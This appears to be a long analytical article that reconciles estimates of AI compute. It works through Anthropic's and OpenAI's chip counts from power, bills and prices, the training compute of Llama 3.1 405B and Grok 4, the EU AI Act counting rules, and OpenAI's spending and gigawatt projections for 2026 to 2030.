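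| Q3 2026 | $9.86 billion | $39.4 billion | 77% |

The press figure for 2025 was 7% below the company's own. For 2026, Epoch AI cited reports in May that Anthropic's compute spending would double from around $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. These figures add up to $9 billion, close to the $8.95 billion in the accounts. But the first-quarter figure was 12% too low and the second-quarter figure was 8% too high, so spending rose by 64% instead of doubling. An analyst who checked only the half-year total would have missed this error in timing.

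### How much each explanation closes

Epoch suggests that Anthropic's capacity may have grown late in the year, its chips may have been cheaper or less power-efficient than OpenAI's, or the power figure and the bill may use different accounting. These effects multiply, so the share of the 1.77-fold gap that each one explains is the logarithm of its factor divided by the logarithm of 1.77.

#### Growth late in the year

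Anthropic's run rate on 31 December 2025 should lie between the averages for the quarters on either side. The midpoint on a log scale is $12.7 billion a year, or 1.73 times the company's total for 2025. OpenAI was growing too, and its estimated run rate of $24.5 billion a year was 1.50 times its 2025 total. Because both companies were growing, only the ratio of these two multiples, 1.15, helps explain the gap, and it accounts for 25% of it.

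Timing can't explain the whole gap. To match the memo at OpenAI's cost per gigawatt, Anthropic would have needed a run rate of about $18 billion, or $4.5 billion a quarter. It spent $3.40 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the company recognises its costs as compute becomes available, so chips running in December should appear in the first-quarter bill. Even if Anthropic had reached the first quarter's average rate by 31 December, timing would explain only 37% of the gap. If OpenAI's run rate was $26.9 billion, the higher estimate from the previous section, timing would explain only 8%.

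#### Less efficient chips

A developer with inefficient chips needs more power for the same compute, so its bill looks small relative to its power. The effect is minor here, since Epoch's medians work out at 862 H100e per megawatt for Anthropic and 892 for OpenAI, a difference of 3%. Even with a Trainium2 share of 80%, the difference would be only 11%. Epoch also makes small adjustments to both companies' power. With these included, Anthropic had 68% of OpenAI's compute, compared with 74% of OpenAI's stated power, which closes 13% of the gap.

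#### Accounting

Using $7.33 billion for Anthropic instead of $6.8 billion closes another 13% of the gap. But the two companies' bills may not cover the same costs. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists cloud fees, data-centre facilities, rented data-centre space, equipment leases and energy among Anthropic's costs, while press reports describe OpenAI's $16.3 billion as cloud compute. If the broader $18.1 billion from OpenAI's audited accounts is the right comparison, Anthropic's bill is 40% of OpenAI's, and the gap is slightly wider than at the start.

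Excluding the chips that cloud partners use to sell Anthropic's models would lower the company's share further, because only Anthropic's bill covers such chips. Whether they are included will matter more for later dates, because cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

A mismatch in the power figures could explain more of the gap. OpenAI knows its own IT power but may have estimated Anthropic's from permits and announcements, which often give facility power. At a PUE of 1.2, 1.4 gigawatts of facility power is 1.17 gigawatts of IT power, and that correction alone would close 32% of the gap. For this to be the explanation, OpenAI must have used two definitions of power in the same comparison, which would be careless but is plausible.

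#### Cheaper chips

If the memo's figures are comparable, price has to account for whatever remains:

| Explanation | Factor | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own total for 2025 | 1.08 | 13% |
| Faster growth late in 2025 | 1.15 | 25% |
| Less compute for the stated power | 1.08 | 13% |
| Lower price per H100e-hour | 1.32 | 49% |

Anthropic would have paid $1.22 per H100e-hour at the end of 2025, compared with $1.61 for OpenAI. This 24% discount is plausible for a company that relies on TPUs and Trainium, which cost less to buy for the same peak performance. If these chips provided three-quarters of Anthropic's compute and it paid $1.61 per H100e-hour for the rest, from Nvidia chips, the custom chips would have cost about $1.08, a third less than Nvidia's.

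There is some evidence against a price that low. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. It would therefore have agreed to terms for much of its late-2025 capacity during 2024, when a one-year H100 rental still cost a little over $2 an hour. This evidence matters less for chips that Amazon and Google make themselves and rent to Anthropic, since both companies have invested in it.

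The 49% is a remainder, though, so an overestimate in the memo could produce it just as a real discount could. If the 1.4 gigawatts were facility power, Anthropic had about 1.0 million H100e and paid $1.44 per H100e-hour, which is in the middle of the 2025 survey prices. The published accounts give no way to distinguish this from 1.19 million H100e at $1.22.

### How much conflict is left

Assuming steady growth, the press figures imply that Anthropic's compute spending was running at $10.8 billion a year at the end of 2025. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, the price implied by Epoch's estimate from OpenAI's bill, that would pay for 722,000 H100e, well below the bottom of the interval from power. This gap is less serious than it looks. If the bill estimate is as uncertain as OpenAI's was, two sound and independent estimates would differ by this much about one time in nine.

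The accounts reduce the conflict considerably. A run rate of $12.7 billion, at the survey's $1.30 to $1.60, gives 0.90 million to 1.11 million H100e, all of it inside Epoch's interval. It is also possible to work out what Anthropic would have paid at each point of that interval:

| Anthropic's compute | Implied price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|
| 842,000 H100e | $1.72 |
| 1.19 million H100e | $1.22 |
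| 1.72 million H100e | $0.84 |

The bottom of Epoch's interval implies that Anthropic paid an ordinary price for Nvidia chips, while the top implies that it paid less than almost any buyer with a known price, perhaps close to what the chips cost their owners to run. The accounts are therefore stronger evidence against the upper half of the interval than the lower half. If we take $1.45 as the middle price and weight the two routes by their precision, we get about 1.1 million H100e, with a 90% interval of roughly 0.84 million to 1.42 million. This central estimate is only slightly below Epoch's, but the top of the interval is 300,000 H100e lower.

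### OpenAI at the end of 2024

A year earlier, the estimates from OpenAI's own figures were further apart. Its stated 0.6 gigawatts of power implies 384,000 H100e (90% interval 276,000 to 485,000), while its cloud spending implies 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000). The spending estimate is 32% higher, but the intervals are so wide that two sound, independent estimates would differ by at least this much about 40% of the time.

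The gap is still worth explaining. OpenAI rounded its power to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so the true figure could have been 0.65, which would add 8% to the power estimate. The chip mix can't add much either, because Nvidia had barely started selling Blackwells. Reading 0.6 gigawatts as facility power would lower the power estimate and widen the gap.

The implied price is more informative. If spending grew steadily between the 2024 and 2025 totals, OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2024 was about $10.2 billion a year. Spread over 384,000 H100e, that is $3.03 per H100e-hour, which was normal in 2023 but high by late 2024. During 2025, the run rate rose by $14.3 billion and the power-based estimate by 1.36 million H100e. The added compute would have cost only $1.20 per H100e-hour, slightly below the lowest price in the 2025 survey. A higher compute estimate for the end of 2024 would make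 both prices more normal, because it would spread the old spending over more chips and the new spending over fewer.

The power figure is probably somewhat low for 2024. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives 412,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 323,000 to 525,000. Epoch AI keeps 384,000. Either choice is defensible because the difference is small.

### Nvidia's production in 2024

In late 2024, an analyst estimating the chips held by the large AI companies found a worse conflict. Earlier reports had said Nvidia would make 1.5 million to 2 million H100s that year. A later report put Hopper output in the fourth quarter alone at 1.5 million. Scaling that figure to the other quarters by revenue suggested as many as 5 million for the year. The analyst thought 5 million implied too little revenue per chip, about $20,000, and settled on 4 million H100e at $25,000 each.

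The analyst was right to reject the lower figure as a count of everything Nvidia sold. The analyst expected about $110 billion of data-centre revenue for the year, and dividing that by 1.5 million to 2 million chips gives $55,000 to $73,000 each, far above any reported price. But the lower figure may have been correct as the reports' count of H100s, because Nvidia was also selling H200s and H20s. The analyst noticed that the H200 might account for some of the difference but couldn't tell how much.

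Epoch's later model has Nvidia selling 3.8 million chips in 2024, close to the analyst's 4 million. In H100e, however, the total is only 3.3 million, because nearly a million of the chips were H20s, each worth 0.15. The analyst had resolved the conflict over the number of chips and was still about 20% too high on compute. (Epoch's model also starts from revenue, so it can't independently confirm the choice.)

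### An order of checking

In the Anthropic and Nvidia cases, much of the disagreement seems to have come from comparing different things. This suggests settling the questions that have definite answers before turning to inputs that an analyst could adjust to close almost any gap.

1. **Definition.** Are both figures IT power, or both chips of the same type? Confusing facility power with IT power changes a result by 20% to 40% at common PUEs.
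2. **Date.** Do both describe the same day? For companies growing as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic, the run rate in December 2025 was 1.5 to 1.7 times the year's total.
3. **Scope.** Do both cover the same chips, including those that cloud partners use to sell the company's models? For OpenAI this could be worth about 25%.
4. **Chip mix.** How much compute does each megawatt or dollar provide? The chips' specifications limit how far this can move the answer.
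5. **Price.** What price would make the two estimates equal, and has anyone paid it?
6. **Source reliability.** Could one of the figures simply be wrong?

The order matters because each answer changes the later questions. An analyst who started with price in Anthropic's case would have concluded that it paid 43% less than OpenAI per gigawatt. After the corrections for date, efficiency and the company's own accounts, the discount needed is 24% per H100e-hour, which is much easier to believe.

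It makes sense to question the source last, even when it is a rival's memo, because an unreliable source could explain a gap of any size in either direction. An analyst who starts there has no reason to continue. In Anthropic's case, that would have meant discarding either the memo or the press reports, but the reports were only 7% off, and the memo fits the accounts tolerably well once the dates match. It is still worth checking a figure's origin at the start to see whether both routes took it from the same place.

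#### Widening the interval

If the checks find nothing and the gap is larger than the two intervals imply, at least one interval is probably too narrow. A simple correction is to divide the gap by its expected standard deviation and, if the ratio is above 1, multiply both estimates' standard deviations by that ratio. For Anthropic before the prospectus, the ratio was about 1.6, which would have widened Epoch's interval to roughly 0.7 million to 2.1 million. With the run rate from the accounts and a price of $1.45, the ratio is below 1 and the interval needs no change. The rule is crude with only two estimates, because a single large gap can be due to chance.

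#### Preferring one route

One route should replace the other when the other has an identifiable fault, such as the $55,000 chips, or when its most important input is much less certain. The better route can change from one date to the next. Rijo reports that $5.0 billion of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026, or half the total, was for short-term commitments, which the company says cost "significantly more" than multi-year commitments for comparable compute. If all the compute cost $1.22 per H100e-hour, the bill implies 3.7 million H100e. If the short-term half cost $3.30, about what Anthropic pays SpaceX, it implies 2.5 million. For that quarter, even a rough power figure from Anthropic itself would be more useful than the exact bill.

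#### When not to average

Averaging suited OpenAI's 2024 estimates because they measured the same thing, their errors were largely separate, and neither had a known fault. Without those conditions, an average can be worse than either estimate. The 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at Anthropic's known Amazon sites is a lower limit, so averaging it with 1.19 million would wrongly lower the estimate. The average of the two Nvidia production figures, 2.9 million, would have been closer to Epoch's 3.3 million H100e than the analyst's 4 million was, but only by luck, because one figure apparently left out several kinds of chip and the other counted H20s as H100s.

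Averaging a mistaken estimate with another one keeps part of the mistake. The estimate of 722,000 H100e from Anthropic's press-reported bill used a run rate that the accounts have since shown to be too low, so analysts should recalculate it before giving it any weight. Averaging can help when a definition is unresolved. If the memo's 1.4 gigawatts are equally likely to be IT power or facility power, 1.1 million H100e is a reasonable number for planning, but the interval has to cover both 1.0 million and 1.19 million, plus the ordinary errors around each.

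## Checking the compute of one training run

The same evidence can also test how much arithmetic went into a single model. The quantity is then a total of operations, and analysts usually derive it in one of two ways. The first starts from the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Training tokens are all the tokens the model processes during training, counting repeats. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

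Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. For these models, *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that estimates the compute of a dozen open models, counts only the active parameters. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, putting the larger number in the formula makes the compute estimate ten times too high.

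The second derivation starts from the hardware:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into operations the model needs. Chips lose time waiting for data from one another, and they sometimes repeat a calculation to save memory. The repeated operations keep the chips busy but don't count towards utilisation.

The peak speed has to match the number format used in training. NVIDIA gives the H100's 16-bit peak as 989 trillion operations per second, half the 8-bit peak used to define the H100-equivalent. An analyst who applies the 8-bit peak to a 16-bit training run gets twice the true total.

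### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published the inputs to both formulas for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.79×10²⁵ operations. The paper's figure is 3.8×10²⁵, presumably from the same formula.

Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours for this model. (The card's figure of 39.3 million is the total for three models of different sizes.) At their 16-bit peak, H100s could perform 1.10×10²⁶ operations in 30.84 million GPU-hours. The two derivations therefore agree if utilisation averaged 34.5%.

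Meta reports a higher utilisation, between 38% and 43% depending on the stage of training. With up to 16,384 GPUs and texts of ordinary length, it was 41%. The results compare as follows:

| Derivation | Operations |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.79×10²⁵ |
| Nvidia's operations per token × tokens | 4.13×10²⁵ |
| GPU-hours at 38% utilisation | 4.17×10²⁵ |
| GPU-hours at 41% utilisation | 4.50×10²⁵ |
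| GPU-hours at 43% utilisation | 4.72×10²⁵ |

The second row is higher than the first because the simple formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the text. In its benchmark for this model, NVIDIA counts 2.17×10¹⁶ operations for a text of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the formula gives. Average utilisation was 37.6% by that count.

The rest of the gap is probably time when the chips did no useful training. If they ran at 41% utilisation whenever they were training, between 8% and 16% of the GPU-hours are unaccounted for, depending on whether Meta included attention in that figure. Some of that time went to restarts, since the paper lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs alone. The hours may also include later stages of training that the 15.6 trillion tokens don't cover.

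The two derivations are not fully independent, because both use the number of operations per token. Engineers calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations per token, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. An error in the operations per token therefore changes both totals equally. The comparison tests whether 15.6 trillion tokens could be processed in 30.84 million GPU-hours at the speed Meta measured, and they could, with some GPU-hours left over.

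#### Cost and power

Meta used its own chips, but renting H100s at the typical 2024 price of $2.00 to $2.50 an hour would have cost $62 million to $77 million. If 16,384 GPUs ran throughout, the GPU-hours amount to 78 days of training. At 1,453 watts per installed chip, the GPUs needed about 24 megawatts of IT power.

According to another passage of the paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the data centre's power use could change by "tens of megawatts" when all the GPUs paused or restarted together. A cluster can't shed more power than it draws, so this rough check would rule out an estimate of 2 megawatts, but it does little to distinguish 24 from 35.

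The emissions figure in Meta's model card does not provide a further check on power. The card lists 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide for the 405B model. Dividing the emissions of each of the three models by its GPU-hours and by the chip's rated power of 700 watts gives about 0.41 kilograms per kilowatt-hour every time, so Meta evidently calculated emissions by multiplying these two numbers by a fixed emissions rate. The figure therefore adds no information about the hours, and it seems to leave out the power used by the rest of the server.

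### The European Union's counting rules

Developers selling models in the European Union may have to do this calculation themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use either method, which the Commission calls "architecture-based" and "hardware-based". The estimate must be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, in the developer's best judgement.

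For Llama 3.1 405B, the hardware method at 41% utilization gives a total 19% higher than the simple formula does. This difference is within the tolerance, and both totals are far above the threshold. The tolerance matters more for smaller models. A developer that reports 8×10²⁴ operations could have used as many as 1.04×10²⁵.

The guidelines also define what to count. For a model that may pose systemic risk, the total includes generating private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and training a larger "parent" model whose outputs help train a smaller one. All operations count equally, whether they use 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

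The Commission works through eight examples but never applies both methods to the same model. Doing so would have been useful for one of them, Model H, which has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 H100-hours to train. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission gets 6.5×10²³ operations. The architecture method would give that total only if the model had trained on 108 trillion tokens, three times the highest token count the Commission gives for any other language model on the list.

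The Commission doesn't name Model H, but it may be Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. For that model, *ÜberWeb* lists 9 trillion tokens and 5.4×10²² operations, a twelfth of the Commission's figure. Utilisation would then have been only 4%, possibly because the GPU-hours include running larger models to help train the small one. The difference matters because the Commission uses 10²³ operations as one sign that a model is general-purpose, and only the Commission's figure exceeds that threshold.

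### Ceilings from spending and power

Most leading developers no longer publish parameters, tokens or GPU-hours. Their spending and power can still limit how large a run could have been:

operations ≤ spending ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

operations ≤ IT power ÷ power per installed chip × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, based on press reports of OpenAI's own projections. The 2025 figure looks about right, since OpenAI's audited accounts show $10.59 billion of research and development payments to Microsoft that year.

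Epoch's estimate from OpenAI's cloud bill implies a price of $1.70 per H100e-hour, at which $9 billion buys 5.3 billion hours. A ceiling should use the lowest plausible price, $1.30, which gives 6.9 billion hours. One H100e using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation performs 1.42×10¹⁸ operations per hour.

The table also includes a ceiling from power. OpenAI's 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 could run 384,000 H100e by Epoch's estimate, and the table assumes that all of them worked on a single model for 90 days:

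| Evidence | H100e-hours | Most operations in one run |
|---|---|---|
| $9 billion at $1.70 | 5.3 billion | 7.5×10²⁷ |
| $9 billion at $1.30 | 6.9 billion | 9.9×10²⁷ |
| 0.6 gigawatts for 90 days | 0.83 billion | 1.2×10²⁷ |

Training in 8-bit numbers could raise each of these by up to a factor of two.

Published estimates for OpenAI's models are much lower than these ceilings. According to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Based on the GPT-4 estimate that Construction Physics cites, that would be about 2.1×10²⁶. The highest spending ceiling is 47 times that estimate, and the power ceiling is less than six times that estimate.

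The power ceiling is tighter mainly because it covers a few months, while the budget covers a year in which the fleet more than quadrupled. Power data can also show whether OpenAI had enough chips for a run, which the budget can't. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations to continue the trend of earlier GPT models. At $1.70 an hour, such a run would have cost about $1.2 billion, or 13% of the research budget, but it would have occupied every chip OpenAI had at the end of 2024 for 76 days. Finding enough chips would have been harder than paying for the run, at least early in 2025.

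A power ceiling has to cover all the sites a developer could use. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for the model, so the company trained it across several. An analyst who took OpenAI's largest data centre as the limit would have set the ceiling too low.

#### Why the budget is such a loose limit

Most research compute doesn't go into the finished models. Developers also use it to test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare three companies:

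| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong. To find the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu took estimates of each model's operations and ran the hardware formula backwards:

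cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The article assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. The most expensive combination costs 4.7 times as much as the cheapest. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, uses chips less efficiently. The article puts utilisation for this stage at 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. The choice of range could change the cost of the stage by a factor of about three.

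One uncertain model can also change the shares a lot. MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of the company's estimated training cost, and the 90% interval for the model's cost runs from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, although its research spending would still include the experiments behind them. OpenAI's share also depends on the assumed life of its research chips, which the company was writing off at $1 billion a year. Epoch assumed a two-year life, which put the chips at $2 billion, and added $3 billion for training. A four-year life would raise the total from $5 billion to $7 billion and lower the share to about 7%.

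Despite these problems, it seems safe to conclude that final runs are a minority of spending, at least for these companies. If between 9.6% and 22.6% of OpenAI's $9 billion went to final runs in 2025, those runs received $0.9 billion to $2.0 billion. At $1.70 an hour and 40% utilisation, that pays for 7×10²⁶ to 1.7×10²⁷ operations across all models combined.

This is a better guess than the ceiling, but OpenAI could have spent a larger share, so the true figure may be higher. It also isn't an independent check on the size of OpenAI's models, because the 9.6% is the estimated cost of models such as GPT-4.5 divided by the 2024 budget. Overestimating the cost of those models would raise both the share and the 2025 result.

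### Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Epoch started from what was known about Grok 3 and made an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up from there. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and that both the hours and the number of operations are uncertain.

Epoch then calculated the electricity used by multiplying the hours by 700 watts, by 2.03 for the rest of the IT equipment, by a PUE of 1.2, and by three-quarters because chips usually draw less than their peak. The result is about 310 gigawatt-hours. Because Epoch calculated this figure from the number of hours, it can't be used to confirm that number.

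Epoch's estimate of the cost also depends on the figure of 246 million chip-hours, although Epoch derived it in two ways. Renting the chips at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour gives a median of $490 million, and adding the chips' loss of value during the run to the cost of electricity gives the same amount. This agreement suggests that the rental price was reasonable for the time. But if the run actually took half as many chip-hours, both estimates would be twice as high as they should be.

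At the H100's 16-bit peak, the GPU-hours could provide 8.8×10²⁶ operations. Epoch estimates that Grok 4's training used 5×10²⁶, which would require an average utilisation of 57%. Meta achieved at most 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, and Grok 4's large amount of reinforcement learning should have lowered its average.

Training partly in 8-bit numbers could explain the difference, since 5×10²⁶ operations is only 29% of the 8-bit peak over those hours. Otherwise, the figure for hours is too low or the figure for operations is too high. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit numbers, 246 million hours give 3.5×10²⁶ operations. This is 30% below Epoch's figure, the largest error the European Commission would tolerate.

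xAI's Colossus 1 data centre had about 167,000 H100e running at the end of 2024. It could have supplied the estimated hours in 61 days, or twice as many in four months, so its size doesn't show how many the training run used.

A July 2026 copy of an Epoch AI summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. There appears to be no comparably detailed published estimate for any closed frontier model released in 2026. Later runs may have been larger, because which runs are known depends on what companies disclose.

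### Why Epoch thinks GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5

In September 2025, a month after GPT-5's release, Epoch judged that GPT-4.5 had "very likely" used more training compute than GPT-5. It gave no total for either model and based its judgement mostly on how training methods had changed.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves. New reasoning techniques then made post-training far more productive. Epoch estimates, from limited data, that a model trained with these techniques could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. It gives the example of a model developed with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, a developer could match that model by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2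 million on post-training.

OpenAI could have used the compute it saved for much more post-training, which would have raised GPT-5's total training compute to GPT-4.5's level. Epoch thinks OpenAI had neither the time nor the data. Post-training at that scale needs many experiments and carefully designed tasks, and competitors such as Anthropic were pressuring OpenAI to release something soon.

The dollar figures don't establish this conclusion, and none of them comes from a bill for GPT-4.5. Epoch estimated GPT-4.5's cost by comparison with Grok 4, and wrote in its notes that it expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million, not $200 million. At 2.1×10²⁶ operations, 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, the cost would be about $295 million.

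In the illustration, post-training spending would have had to grow about ninetyfold, from $2 million to $182 million, for the smaller model to match GPT-4.5. Epoch cites an estimate that developers can scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, a ninetyfold increase takes about eight months, and GPT-5 came out eleven months after the new techniques appeared. Epoch's argument therefore depends on its judgement that experiments and data held OpenAI back, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to check.

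Epoch used OpenAI's research budget only to qualify its argument. The budget rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion, so Epoch thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch didn't use power data in the comparison. It mentioned new data centres such as Abilene only as a reason to expect that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5.

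Whether GPT-5 took more compute to train than GPT-4.5 could also depend on the definition of training compute. Epoch notes that a developer can use a larger model to generate synthetic data for a smaller one. If OpenAI did this for GPT-5, the Commission's rules would count the compute used to generate the data (unless the data was public) but not the compute used to train the larger model. Counting both could put GPT-5 above GPT-4.5.

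## Checking a projection of future compute

A forecast of AI compute describes chips that nobody has bought yet, so an analyst can't check it by counting chips. But the two identities from the opening section still hold, so any projected number of chips implies an amount of spending and a demand for power. An analyst can compare both with the budgets and building plans that companies draw up for their own reasons.

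### The cost of a gigawatt-year

For a developer that rents its chips, the most convenient link between power and money is the cost of using one gigawatt of them for a year:

cost per gigawatt-year = spending in the year ÷ average gigawatts in use

OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. If it added the same amount every month, its capacity averaged 1.25 gigawatts and it paid $13.0 billion per gigawatt-year. If its capacity instead grew by the same percentage every month, more of the growth came late in the year, so the average was lower, at (1.9 − 0.6) ÷ ln(1.9 ÷ 0.6), or 1.13 gigawatts, and the cost was $14.5 billion per gigawatt-year.

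Rental prices give similar figures, but the cost varies with the chip. At the August 2025 survey prices and Epoch's power per chip, a gigawatt-year costs $7.8 billion with H100s, $13.8 billion with GB200s and $15.7 billion with GB300s.

The cost per gigawatt-year also changes from year to year. In 2024 OpenAI spent $6.8 billion and grew from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts, or $17 billion to $19 billion per gigawatt-year. Applying that cost to 2025 capacity would have predicted spending of about $21 billion, 30% too high. Rounding in the 2023 and 2024 power figures could explain part of the error. But 2025 is the only year in which the method can be tested on OpenAI, and the result doesn't justify much precision.

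### Does $50 billion fit 5 to 6 gigawatts?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in court that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) reports. Epoch AI cites forecasts by unnamed third parties that OpenAI would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of that year. The table shows what this growth would cost, starting from 1.9 gigawatts:

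| How capacity grows during 2026 | Average gigawatts | Bill at $13.0 billion per gigawatt-year | Bill at $14.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the additions in the first quarter | 3.8–4.5 | $50–58 billion | $56–65 billion |
| Equal amounts every month | 3.5–4.0 | $45–51 billion | $50–57 billion |
| Equal percentages every month | 3.2–3.6 | $42–46 billion | $46–52 billion |
| Half the additions in the last quarter | 3.1–3.4 | $40–45 billion | $44–50 billion |

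The $13.0 billion figure assumes growth by the same amount each month in 2025, and the $14.5 billion figure assumes growth by the same percentage. An analyst who makes the same assumption for both years finds that $50 billion corresponds to 5.7 or 5.8 gigawatts at the end of 2026, depending on the assumption. Using a different assumption for each year widens the range to between 5.0 and 6.8 gigawatts.

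The plan and the forecasts agree, which was not guaranteed. With equal monthly additions, reaching 10 gigawatts would have cost $77 billion to $86 billion, and reaching only 3 gigawatts would have cost $32 billion to $36 billion. But the forecasters may have based their forecasts on OpenAI's spending, in which case the agreement only confirms their arithmetic.

A constant cost per gigawatt-year is also doubtful for 2026, because the new chips were mostly Blackwells and rents were rising. If the original 1.9 gigawatts still cost $13.0 billion per gigawatt-year and OpenAI added GB300s in equal monthly amounts at the 2025 survey price, $50 billion would get it to 5.1 gigawatts. If rent for the new chips was 30% higher, in line with the increase Epoch AI reported in May, it would reach only 4.4. If half of the additions arrived in the last quarter, OpenAI would pay for them for only a few months,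 and the two results would rise to 6.2 and 5.2 gigawatts.

Some evidence suggests that the growth did come late. *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*, the Russian trade site Sostav's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, puts OpenAI's operating loss at $10.1 billion in the second quarter (a margin of −150%) and $10.9 billion in the third (on revenue of $10 billion). Total costs therefore rose from about $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion in one quarter.

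Cash figures suggest that OpenAI may even have spent more than it planned. In December, the company was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that its revenue was heading for about $36 billion, which implies total spending of roughly $81 billion. For 2025, Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026) gives revenue of $13 billion and apparent cash burn of $8 billion, which implies spending of $21 billion. Cloud compute was 78% of that. At the same share, the 2026 compute bill would be about $63 billion. The share could easily have changed, but a bill far below $50 billion looks unlikely.

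Epoch AI expected OpenAI's growth to 5 to 6 gigawatts to mean about four times as much compute. Measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), the increase is a little smaller. Adding the compute from 3.1 to 4.1 gigawatts of Blackwells to OpenAI's current 1.74 million H100e gives 5.3 million to 6.7 million H100e, which is 3.0 to 3.9 times the current total.

#### Plans for 2027 and 2030

OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. Growing from 5.5 to 12 gigawatts in equal monthly steps would cost $114 billion to $137 billion that year, at $13.0 billion to $15.7 billion per gigawatt-year. CNA reports that OpenAI expects $105 billion of revenue and $40 billion of cash burn in 2027, which implies $145 billion in total spending. If 78% of that again goes to compute, the compute budget would be $113 billion, just below the bottom of the range. OpenAI could therefore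 reach 12 gigawatts on this budget only if most of the new capacity arrives late in the year, prices fall or other costs shrink.

The longer plan was harder to reconcile. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* that OpenAI wrote in a memo that it would have 30 gigawatts by 2030. If capacity reached 5.5 gigawatts at the end of 2026, 12 at the end of 2027 and 30 at the end of 2030, the total would be about 71 gigawatt-years. At the 2025 cost per gigawatt-year, that would cost $0.9 trillion to $1.0 trillion.

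In February 2026 OpenAI's target for compute spending through 2030 was about $600 billion, which would pay for this path only if a gigawatt-year cost no more than $8.5 billion. Hess (2026) reports in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* that the target had risen to $750 billion by July, and a company presentation from the same month put it at $856 billion. The $856 billion figure works out to $12.1 billion per gigawatt-year, close to what OpenAI paid in 2025. Stan cautions that this figure covers "computing power and infrastructure" and may include more than the $600 billion did. If the categories are similar, the spending target has moved closer to what this path would cost at 2025 prices.

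### Growth rates for the world

For the whole world, the same reasoning works with growth rates:

growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

growth in compute installed = growth in power × growth in performance per watt

Epoch AI estimates that the largest cloud companies' capex is growing about 70% a year and that chips' cost-effectiveness improves about 30% a year over the long run. Since 2023, the performance that the average dollar buys has grown faster, by 49% a year. The GB200 provides 76% more compute per megawatt than the H100 and arrived about two years later, which is an improvement of roughly 33% a year.

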